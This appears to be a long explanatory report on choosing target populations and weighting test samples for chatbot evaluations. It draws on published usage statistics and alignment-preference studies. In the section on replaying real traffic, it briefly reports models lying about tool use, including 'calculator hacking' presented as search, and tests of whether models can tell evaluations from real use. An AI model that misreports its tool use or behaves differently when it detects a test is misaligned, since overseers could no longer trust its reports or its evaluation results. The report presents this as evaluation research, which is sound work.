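| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Users aged 25 to 64 sent two-thirds of messages in September 2026. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five is now a request for information.

Some changes in who uses ChatGPT, and for what, are recent. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August that people over 35 had a 5% higher share of messages than a year earlier. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the ranking of countries between the first and second quarters of 2026. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) found that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of Americans' work-related messages in a year.

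A test of 1,000 prompts built to match ChatGPT use in July 2024 would have contained 135 technical prompts and 20 involving images or other media. To match use in September 2026, it would need 46 technical prompts and 88 involving media. If the chatbot were worse at media prompts than at technical ones, its score on the old test could stay the same while the average quality of its answers to real users fell. A population statement therefore needs the date of its data and a rule for when to revise the statement, for example whenever a group's share has moved by five percentage points. Under that rule, a statement from July 2024 would have needed revision for age, gender, work use and three of the four topics in the table.

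Readers can also mistake a change in the records for a change in behaviour. OpenAI thinks technical work is probably moving to Codex, which Signals excludes, so the fall from 13.5% to 4.6% doesn't mean that people have stopped using OpenAI's products to write code. New editions can mislead readers too. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that a 2025 OpenAI paper put non-work messages above 70% by June of that year, while version 3.0 gives 67.8% for September 2026. The apparent growth in work use may come entirely from the change of method, because OpenAI enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months for version 3.0, and the new figure for mid-2024 is almost five points below the paper's.

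### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. It includes a usage index that adjusts each country's use for its population:

Usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

Anthropic (2026) gives Denmark an index of 2.1, based on data from November 2025. If Denmark had 0.1% of the world's working-age people, this would mean that Danes accounted for 0.21% of Claude use. A country whose share of use matched its share of working-age people would have an index of 1.

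Countries can rank differently by total use and by the index. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic reported that the US accounted for 21.6% of Claude use and India came second. But nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people live in India, so its index cannot have been much above 1 and was probably well below it. An evaluator who chose test languages from the countries with the highest index might therefore leave out Indian languages, which a list based on total use would include.

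*Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the June 2026 edition ranked Australia first. In the table below, "augmentation" is Anthropic's term for conversations in which the user works with Claude rather than handing over the whole task.

| | September 2025 edition | June 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Highest index | Israel | Australia |
| Australia | Third, behind Singapore | First, with an index above 6 |
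| Augmentation, all countries | 47% | 51.4% |

Anthropic had updated its data pipeline by the June edition, so the small rise in augmentation may not be real. Australia's move is harder to attribute to method alone, but the index is relative, so a country can rise in the ranking because use grew more slowly elsewhere.

Records for one chatbot are a poor guide to the users of another. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic found no sign that countries with little Claude use were catching up with the rest. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that countries with little ChatGPT use were catching up. The two findings cover different periods, but a start-up cannot assume that either company's figures describe its own users.

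### Messages, accounts, people and people affected

The index counts use, so a small group of very heavy users could produce an index of 6 even if Australians are not six times as likely as other people to use Claude. An invented town where 100 people use a chatbot shows how much this matters. Thirty of the users are aged 18 to 24 and send 20 messages a week each, and ten of them have a second account. The other 70 are older and send five messages a week each. Each older user also asks about one person who doesn't use the chatbot, such as a small child or an ageing parent.

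| Unit counted | Aged 18–24 | All others | Share aged 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a week | 600 | 350 | 63% |
| Accounts | 40 | 70 | 36% |
| Users | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| People affected | 30 | 140 | 18% |

Young adults are a clear majority or a small minority, depending on the row. An evaluator should count messages to estimate how often the chatbot gives a bad answer, but needs the last row to estimate how many people a bad answer could hurt. No company's logs contain the data for that row.

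The age figures in Signals count messages, so the 30.6% reported for adults under 25 is their share of adult users' messages, not of adult users. Counting messages also gives more weight to established users, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The same analysis sometimes counts weekly active users instead, and more than half of them mainly use a language other than English. OpenAI doesn't always distinguish users from messages. Its *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) states that a little under 60% of Indian "users" have typically masculine names, but the chart beside this statement is labelled as showing messages.

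Adding up several companies' users counts many people more than once. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* summarises a 2026 Pew survey in which 44% of US adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. Those shares add up to 99%, but only 49% of adults use chatbots.

*How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combined as a share of each country's population. The average share across the countries in an intergovernmental partnership on AI rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. In Singapore, the share rose from 36% to 63%. The estimates depend on a web-analytics firm's panel, which may be less reliable for small countries.

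### Who is missing

Children are the most obvious gap. OpenAI excludes users who declare an age under 18, so Signals can't show how many children use ChatGPT or what they ask it, and a specification based on Signals would leave children out. There are good reasons not to publish data on children's conversations, but a company that omits them can at least state that its figures describe only adults.

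Usage records also contain little information about people who reach a model through another company's product. If a pharmacy chain builds an advice service on Claude, Anthropic's customer is the pharmacy, and the patients have no Claude accounts. Anthropic does sample this traffic. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of it was automated, compared with about half of Claude.ai use, and 4% involved educational tasks, compared with 12% on Claude.ai. But those figures describe tasks, so an evaluator would have to ask the pharmacy how old its patients are or which languages they speak. Mollins and colleagues' web-traffic measure leaves out this kind of use completely.

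A chatbot's outputs can also affect people who never use it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a team with the International Rescue Committee in Burkina Faso that asked Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. According to the dashboards, clinics had seen over 6,000 women during pregnancy, but health workers had attended just 1,762 births, and the team is investigating why. In Anthropic's usage data, this work would appear as a handful of conversations about data processing. If Claude had misread the registers, the team might have sent help to the wrong clinics, and the women would have suffered as a result.

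### What surveys and impact assessments can add

A survey can reach people who have never used the product or who gave up on it. It can also collect information that logs rarely contain, such as income, whether a question was about someone else, and what happened afterwards. For the rash mode, a researcher could approach parents in nurseries and clinic waiting rooms and ask when they last worried about a rash and where they turned for advice. The answers would cover parents who phoned a nurse because the chatbot didn't work in their language.

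A survey only works if it starts from the right list of people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to speak to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The sample was enormous, but because Anthropic interviewed only its own users, more interviews of the same kind would not reach people who can't get Claude or don't want it. Surveys are also slow, and respondents may not know that a tool they use, such as a pharmacy's advice service, runs on a language model. Mollins and colleagues used web traffic partly because existing surveys cover a limited set of countries and dates and are difficult to adjust as the technology changes.

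An impact assessment starts with what the system does and identifies who could gain or lose from it. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems, including public bodies, to identify the groups likely to be affected. An assessment of the rash mode would begin with the child and the carer. It should then include the other children at the nursery, who could catch an infection that the chatbot had called harmless, and patients in an emergency department, who would wait longer if the chatbot sent too many families there. Neither of these groups would appear in a log as users. The method's weakness is that it produces a list without numbers, and the list depends on what its writer knows. A paediatric nurse, for example, would probably think of groups that a product manager would miss.

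### What privacy protection rules out

Companies hold far more detailed records than they publish. OpenAI (2026) releases no message text, reports only on sufficiently large groups, and adds random noise to its statistics using differential privacy, which limits how much any single message can affect what it publishes. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a lower epsilon means more noise. For July to September 2026, OpenAI set epsilon at 1, so adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7 (e¹), apart from a very small allowance for exceptions.

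OpenAI also suppresses any figure based on 100 or fewer messages, after weighting. In a sample of a million, a subject that accounts for one message in 10,000 would produce about 100 messages, so its figure could be suppressed even without a breakdown by age or country. An evaluator can't use such files to learn how many grandparents ask about infants' rashes in Spanish, and can't contact those users to find out whether the advice was right.

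These protections are worth having because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an employer or an insurer. But they leave outsiders dependent on the questions a company chooses to answer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data with a privacy-preserving tool, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. An evaluator could use a similar arrangement to estimate what share of questions about rashes concern children under five, without reading any conversations. Anthropic would still control access, and its pilot was small.

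### Why observed use should not define the population

Even if a company solved these problems and knew exactly who used its chatbot, critics of relying on usage data would still object that the records describe who uses the product at its current price, in the languages it handles well and in the countries where the company offers it. If the company tests only for those people, it has little reason to improve the product for anyone else.

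In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had, on average, a 0.7% higher usage index. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would have an index about 60% higher (2^0.7 ≈ 1.6). Higher income also brings better internet connections and more office jobs, so price is only part of the explanation, but none of this shows that people in poorer countries need the product less. The kind of use also varies by plan. In September 2026, according to Rijo, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go. A company could therefore change its apparent population by changing its prices, without changing the model.

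Language is the clearest example of what a company could miss. Among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest relative growth in share since July 2023. An evaluator who defined the target population from the 2023 logs would have had little reason to test in Burmese, and so would not have examined the answers that at least a million people now receive in it.

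Usage records are still needed despite this objection, because a company that defined its population purely by intention could choose the people its product already serves well and leave out the rest. Usage data make that harder because anyone can compare them with the stated population. The company should treat the records as a minimum and test for every group that already uses the product in significant numbers, or warn that group that it hasn't. It can then add the people it hopes to reach and those an impact assessment identifies, with a reason for each, and decide separately how much weight each group gets in the overall score. For the rash mode, that could mean testing in Spanish before many Spanish speakers use it, and testing with photographs of children whose parents have never opened the app.

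## Drawing a test sample and weighting the results

A company that has decided whom its chatbot is for still needs test cases that represent those people and a way to combine the results. An evaluator can work through seven steps:

1. Name the quantity to estimate, such as the share of users' rash questions that the chatbot answers safely.
2. Divide the target population into groups whose results may differ, and find out each group's share.
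3. Find a sampling frame that contains cases from every group.
4. Set a minimum number of cases for each group.
5. Run the test, grading every group by the same rules.
6. Weight each group's result by its share of the target population.
7. Report the result for each group as well as the average.

The first step is easy to skip. NIST notes that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making clear which quantity they are estimating. A small invented example shows how much the choice of quantity matters.

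### Three pass rates from one test

A chatbot has three groups of users, A, B and C. An evaluator collects 1,000 of their questions, and clinicians mark each of the chatbot's answers as a pass or a fail.

| Group | Share of users | Share of messages | Test cases | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 150 | 132 | 88% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 50 | 38 | 76% |

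The raw pass rate is 93.0% (930 of 1,000). But 80% of the cases come from group A, which gets the best answers and makes up only 30% of users, so the raw rate describes this set of cases and not the pass rate across the chatbot's users.

Post-stratification corrects the imbalance. In a population of N users, a group with share q has q × N members. If the group's pass rate is r, then q × N × r of its members get a good answer to a typical question. Adding up the groups and dividing by N gives the rate for the whole population, and N cancels out:

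Post-stratified pass rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the target population × group's pass rate)

Weighted by users, the overall rate of good answers is (0.30 × 95%) + (0.50 × 88%) + (0.20 × 76%) = 87.7%. Weighted by messages, it is (0.60 × 95%) + (0.30 × 88%) + (0.10 × 76%) = 91.0%. The first figure estimates how often a randomly chosen user gets a good answer, and the second how often a randomly chosen message does. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes that "the choice of target determines the question answered" and uses the same method to estimate how much of the web AI has written.

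Two sets of weights are reasonable for a chatbot as long as the report labels them, although using several sets can look like indecision. *Comment* (2007), a reply to a paper on survey weighting, asks whether a statistical agency should really use one set for unemployment and another for poverty.

Changing the weights doesn't always change which model comes first. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored language models on a large multiple-choice exam under three weightings. One counted every subject equally, one counted every question equally, and one gave extra weight to science and mathematics. The scores changed but the ranking didn't. The leader stayed about 10 points ahead of the runner-up under all three weightings, but reweighting can change the order of models whose scores are closer.

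### What unequal weights cost

Post-stratification is equivalent to giving each test case a weight. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) defines this weight as the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Under user weights, each case from group A counts as 0.375 of a case (0.30 ÷ 0.80), each from group B as 3.33 and each from group C as 4. The 200 cases from B and C therefore account for 70% of the weight in the average, and the 800 from A for only 30%.

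The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size. It is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision. If every result has the same variance, V, and w is a case's weight, the variance of the weighted average is V × (sum of w²) ÷ (sum of w)². The variance of a simple average of m cases is V ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives:

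Effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

*weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, gives an equivalent formula. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,579, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 2,579, or about 388. The 1,000 test cases therefore give about as much precision as 388 equally weighted cases would. With message weights, the same test has an effective sample size of 800, because its mix of cases is closer to the mix of messages.

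Kish's formula is an approximation. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, points out that its usual justification requires the chance of selection to be unrelated to the result. Here the two are related, because the evaluator sampled group A most heavily and A has the highest pass rate. For the user-weighted average, Kish's formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, while a direct calculation from the three groups gives 3.5. The raw 93.0% has a margin of only 1.6 points, but it is a less accurate estimate of the pass rate for users.

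Weighting is not always worth the added noise. If all three groups had the same pass rate, the weights would make the estimate noisier without correcting anything, as *Comment* notes.

Weighting doesn't make the result for a single group more precise either. Group C's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 50), or about 12 points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be from 64% to 88%. Group C needs more cases, because running the same 50 again would help only a little. NIST separates the variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question, and repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty from inconsistency.

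The evaluator could have avoided most of the loss by dividing the 1,000 cases differently. The table assumes the same pass rates and user weights throughout.

| Division of cases | A | B | C | Margin for the average | Margin for group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 800 | 150 | 50 | 3.5 points | 11.8 points |
| In proportion to users | 300 | 500 | 200 | 2.0 points | 5.9 points |
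| In proportion to the square root of each share | 322 | 415 | 263 | 2.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 2.1 points | 4.6 points |

Hadfield and Konya suggest the square-root rule to give small groups more cases without neglecting large ones. In this example, even giving every group the same number of cases barely reduces the precision of the average, and it cuts group C's margin of error by more than half. With dozens of groups of very different sizes, the average would lose more precision.

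To set a minimum sample size in advance, an evaluator can assume a pass rate of 50%, which gives the widest margin of error. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 97 cases per group, and a margin of 5 points requires 385.

Some methods let evaluators decide where to add cases while the test is running. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimated how people of different ages rate the politeness of a text. They corrected a language model's guesses with a small number of human ratings, and collected more ratings from groups for which they expected the guesses to be poor. Raters aged 50 and over supplied 12.2 ratings on average, up from 9.2 under uniform sampling, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points.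 An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide whether accuracy matters more for the hardest group or on average.

### What reweighting assumes

Post-stratification treats the tested members of a group as a random sample of the whole group. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, calls this the method's implicit model. It assumes that results within a group are the same, on average, in the sample and in the target population.

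Suppose group C consists of carers who write in Spanish, and the evaluator found all 50 carers in its sample through a university clinic. They may describe symptoms more clearly than other carers in the group. If the pass rate for the whole group is really 60%, the user-weighted average is 84.5%, not 87.7%. The evaluator could not detect this error from the 1,000 results. The assumption could also fail if heavy users, who supply most of the questions in a log, have learned to phrase them in ways that suit the chatbot.

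A natural remedy is to use finer groups, such as Spanish-speaking carers by age and education. The evaluator then needs to know each combination's share of the population, and these figures often don't exist. Gelman describes the usual workaround of weighting the sample to match the population total for each characteristic separately.

The workaround can hide a real uncertainty. Imagine that 30% of users are over 60 and 20% write in Spanish, but nobody knows how many do both. The test finds these pass rates:

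| | Writes in English | Writes in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or under | 92% | 84% |
| Over 60 | 88% | 60% |

The average is 89.2% if nobody over 60 writes in Spanish and 85.2% if everyone who writes in Spanish is over 60. Assuming that age and language are unrelated gives 88.0%. *Bounding MrP* (2026) proposes reporting the whole range for estimates that combine regression with post-stratification. In its two applications, to Swiss referendums and to American opinion on same-sex marriage, the ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

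### Carrying a result to another population

An evaluator may also want to apply a result to people the test was not designed to cover, such as when a company takes an American rash service to Kenya. Statisticians call this a question of transportability. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) defines the goal as working out what a study's results would have been in a different population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe transportability as a "license" to transfer results, which depends on assumptions about how the two populations differ. Their theory covers treatment effects in experiments, but the reasoning also applies to test results.

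The evaluator lists the differences between the two places and asks which of them could change the result. More of the Kenyan children will have dark skin, so the evaluator can give more weight to the results for dark skin if the American test included enough of those photographs. If some infections are common in Kenya but absent from the test, the evaluator has no results to reweight and must collect new cases. The right answer may also change. "Go to the emergency department tonight" could be poor advice for a family five hours from a hospital, so Kenyan clinicians would need to grade the answers again.

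Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Evaluators often do this when they warn that results "may not generalise". A statement such as "we assume that Kenyan carers' photographs are as clear as American ones" would be more useful, because someone in Kenya could check it.

Guessing how well a result will transfer is risky. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tested AI agents on medical prediction tasks, including some with patients from new populations. Moving to a new hospital cut scores on a sepsis task to 41–63% of their original level, but scores on another task with new hospitals hardly changed.

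Statistical methods can reduce the amount of new grading needed. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines human ratings from the tested population with a model's predicted ratings for both the tested and deployment populations. It then corrects for differences between the populations and for selection in who supplied the human ratings. These corrections depend on what the human raters saw, so if the original test left out an infection, new cases of it would still be needed.

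### A group missing from the frame

Suppose there is also a fourth group, D, which makes up 10% of the population but does not appear in the sampling frame. Perhaps its members have stopped using the chatbot because it handles their language so badly. Groups A, B and C make up the other 90% in the same proportions as before, so their combined pass rate is still 87.7%.

If the chatbot failed every case from group D, the overall rate would be 0.90 × 87.7%, or about 79%. If it passed every case, the rate would be 10 points higher, or about 89%. Weighting can't narrow this range because group D has no results to weight, and neither can testing more people from A, B and C, however many are added. Hadfield and Konya call such empty groups "uncorrectable". *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) treats sampling in general as a missing-data problem, in which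 the only certain conclusion about units without data is a range of this kind. Sampling error widens the range in this example to roughly 76–92%.

*Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), a study of Uruguay's 2023 census, gives a formula for the error that results from ignoring the missing people:

Coverage bias = missing share × (average for people covered − average for people missing)

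If group D's true pass rate were 60%, the reported 87.7% would be too high by 0.10 × 27.7, or about 2.8 points. The Uruguayan census mainly missed people in vulnerable parts of the population, who differed from those it counted. Chatbot logs also tend to miss people the product serves badly, so the top of the 79–89% range is much less plausible than the middle.

A worst-case range can still settle a decision when only 10% of the population is missing. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such ranges for surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because they were often too conservative. That criticism is fair when 40% of the population is missing, since the range is then 40 points wide. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) suggests asking whether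 an action would be justified across the whole range. A company that requires a pass rate of 75% could go ahead without knowing anything about group D, but one that requires 85% would need to know more about that group first.

Such a company should collect test cases from group D, and it wouldn't need many. If 100 cases gave a pass rate of 60%, the margin of error for the group would be nearly 10 points either way. Because the group counts for only a tenth of the average, the range of uncertainty it adds to the overall rate would shrink from 10 points to about 2.

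### Sampling from real traffic

The most realistic sampling frame for a chatbot test is the messages people have already sent to the chatbot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses past conversations to test a model before releasing it. The researchers drew a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and AI graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the same graders checked real traffic to see whether the predicted rates of misbehaviour were right. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

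OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares this method with "challenging prompts", real messages that had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed traffic correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

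Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live product rather than to changes in what users asked. Engineers can probably fix these differences. Overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model was about as accurate as replaying traffic, because many rates barely changed. Replaying traffic was most valuable when rates did change.

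Real messages also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and 99–100% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

Like OpenAI Signals, this frame still leaves out business accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. It also omits temporary chats and any conversation with a file attachment, which would probably exclude a parent's photo of a rash. An evaluator who wanted to test such cases would have to find them elsewhere, no matter how many conversations OpenAI replayed.

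Privacy is the other difficulty. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and published only overall rates, but outside evaluators can't use the conversations. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to its release in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, WildChat did surprisingly well for data two to three years old, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. It did far worse on misbehaviour connected with long tasks and tools, which its mostly short chats rarely involve.

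Researchers can also recruit users directly. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people installed a browser extension that checked chatbots' replies for risks during their everyday use. Over two weeks, it analysed 6,674 replies and flagged roughly two in five. The participants' consent solves much of the privacy problem, but 45 people are too few to represent a country, and the extension relied on an AI model to flag replies.

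Replaying a single reply also misses harms that build up slowly. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday settings, gives the example of people who come to rely too heavily on a chatbot over many conversations. This can happen even if no single answer is wrong. Detecting it requires following the same people over time, which costs far more than replaying logs.

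### Rare and severe harms

Random samples of real traffic are poor at finding rare failures. If a failure has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for a small p gives roughly:

Highest plausible failure rate after no failures = 3 ÷ n

This rule gives the earlier limit of about 1% for 300 reviewed conversations. If 1,000 cases contain no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

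Written scenarios are better here because the tester decides how often the dangerous situation occurs. If, as before, one rash question in 1,000 concerns a dangerous rash, a random sample of 3,000 questions would contain about three dangerous cases. If clinicians instead prepared 300 dangerous cases and the chatbot missed the emergency in six, the failure rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Multiplying 2% by one in 1,000 gives an estimated two missed emergencies per 100,000 rash questions.

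That last step needs a figure for how common dangerous rashes are. It also assumes that the clinicians' cases are about as hard as real ones, but clinicians may write tidier descriptions than a frightened parent would. A sensible compromise is to oversample real messages that probably concern emergencies and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for future versions of their method. The evaluator also has to sample some messages that looked harmless, because a filter for likely emergencies will miss a few.

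Searching logs for problem conversations helps find new kinds of failure, but it doesn't measure how common they are. In another project, OpenAI had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its Model Spec. An evaluator who treated them as a random sample would overstate how often violations occur.

### Averages, worst groups and minimum standards

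The average is the right figure for predicting the total number of bad answers, but gains in one group can hide losses in another. If group B's pass rate rose by 4 points and group C's fell by 5, the user-weighted average would go up by a point. An average can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested how often AI assistants responded unsafely to harmful requests. One model's unsafe rate for physical harm was 9.2 points below its own average, and its rate for psychological harm was 8.4 points above it.

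Reporting the worst group, here C at 76%, prevents this. However, the worst result is partly bad luck, especially when there are many small groups. If a chatbot had a true pass rate of 90% in each of 20 groups, and an evaluator tested 50 cases per group, the lowest result would typically be about 82%. A company should therefore test the worst group again with new cases before acting on the result, or it may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

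A minimum standard requires every group to reach a fixed pass rate, and it suits decisions about whether to release a product. The company has to set the standard and define the groups before the test, or it can merge a weak group into a strong one afterwards. It also has to decide whether the measured pass rate or the whole interval must meet the standard. With a standard of 70%, group C passes on its result of 76%, but its interval starts at 64%, so its true pass rate could be below the standard. If the company wants the whole interval above 70%, it needs about 195 cases from group C instead of 50, assuming the pass rate stays at 76%. The company can't claim that every group meets the standard until it has tested group D, which has no result yet.

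## Checking whose judgements an alignment evaluation collected

The pass rates in the examples above assumed that clinicians can tell a good answer about a rash from a bad one. Experts can't settle every question in this way. Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her daughter has a mild rash and that keeping her home from nursery would cost a day's pay. One reply might stress the risk to the other children and another the family's need for the money, and reasonable people would disagree about which is better. If a company reports that people approve of its model's replies to such questions, the finding depends on which people it asked and what it showed them. Readers can put five questions to any study of this kind:

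1. Who took part, and how did the researchers find them?
2. In which language did they read the prompts and answers?
3. Who chose the prompts?
4. Which answers could people choose between?
5. How did the researchers combine the judgements of people who disagreed?

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study and a project led by researchers at Meta are good test cases because both describe their methods in detail. For the Meta-led project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. They also built Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, and presented both the survey and the dataset at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The two are easy to confuse, but the researchers recruited separately for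 each, and the dataset comes from 3,603 paid annotators.

| | OpenAI's study | Survey by Zhang and colleagues | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,000 in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries |
| Language | Everyone had to read English, but could explain their choices in their own language | The main local language (Hindi or English in India) | The same languages, but with instructions in English |
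| Prompts | Synthetic ones that OpenAI selected | 60 everyday requests that the researchers selected | Some from the researchers, some from the annotators |
| Answers | Three that a model wrote to reflect different opinions, and one from GPT-4o | Two with opposite values, one balanced, and one default answer | Four, most or all of them written together so as to differ |
| Disagreement | Average agreement with an AI ranker | A score for each person | Each person's choices, published separately |

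### Who took part, and in which language

OpenAI's participants were originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and experience with AI. The sample was still small for the claim that OpenAI surveyed people "worldwide". If a third of 1,000 people lived in the US, the other 18 countries where participants lived averaged about 37 people each. A percentage based on 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the study can't show what people in Kenya or Chile think.

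OpenAI lists the sample size and the English requirement among the study's limitations. According to its own usage figures, more than half of ChatGPT's weekly users mainly use a language other than English. Many of them can read English, but those who can't were missing from the sampling frame.

The Meta-led survey did better on both points. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the US. Only the samples in this survey, 15,000 people in total, are nationally representative.

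For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI rather than all its adults. The labelling company they hired could mostly invite the right mix of people, but the mix of those who took up the work was different. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation software that they needed help by video call. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment aimed at missing groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to their targets. They could only balance education less closely, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

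Two-thirds of the comparisons in the dataset are in languages other than English, but the annotators had to read their instructions in English and explain their choices in English so that staff could check the quality of the work. The dataset therefore has no judgements from Italians who know only Italian, even though it contains plenty of Italian text. A reader who looked only at the languages of the prompts would miss this.

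The instructions given to annotators matter as well as how they were recruited. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Many labelling projects instead give annotators rules. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the values annotators apply are often chosen by someone with power over them, such as a project manager or a client. Then the reference population is whoever wrote the rules, and recruiting more diverse annotators changes little.

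### Who chose the prompts

OpenAI picked prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective, and each participant reviewed between five and 20 of them. This is a sensible way to find disagreements, but it means the results don't estimate how often people would approve of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use, where many requests are for things like recipes and spelling corrections and approval might well be higher. On the other hand, participants could not raise a topic that had not occurred to OpenAI.

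OpenAI also notes that participants judged each case in isolation. Someone might favour letting adults request erotica without having thought about how the same rule would affect children. The study recorded participants' first reactions to individual conversations, which can differ from the general policy they would want.

PRISM, a dataset from 2024, instead let participants write their own prompts. It was a large improvement on earlier datasets. Anthropic's public preference dataset from 2022 contains about 169,000 comparisons, but only 115 people made them, 28 of whom made the majority, and the data doesn't identify who made each one. PRISM has choices from 1,500 people and links each choice to the person who made it. But about 99% of its comparisons are in English, and *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) describes PRISM's participants as English speakers. Only 473 of them, in the US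 and the UK, belong to samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

When people write their own prompts, usually only one person judges each prompt. If older participants give a chatbot lower ratings, they might have higher standards, or they might have asked about pensions, which the chatbot handled badly. To separate these explanations, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), an English and German study of replies about gender, showed every participant the same prompts and replies. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 other prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same request.

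### Which answers people could choose between

A well-drawn sample can still give a misleading result if the answers people can choose from are too similar. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

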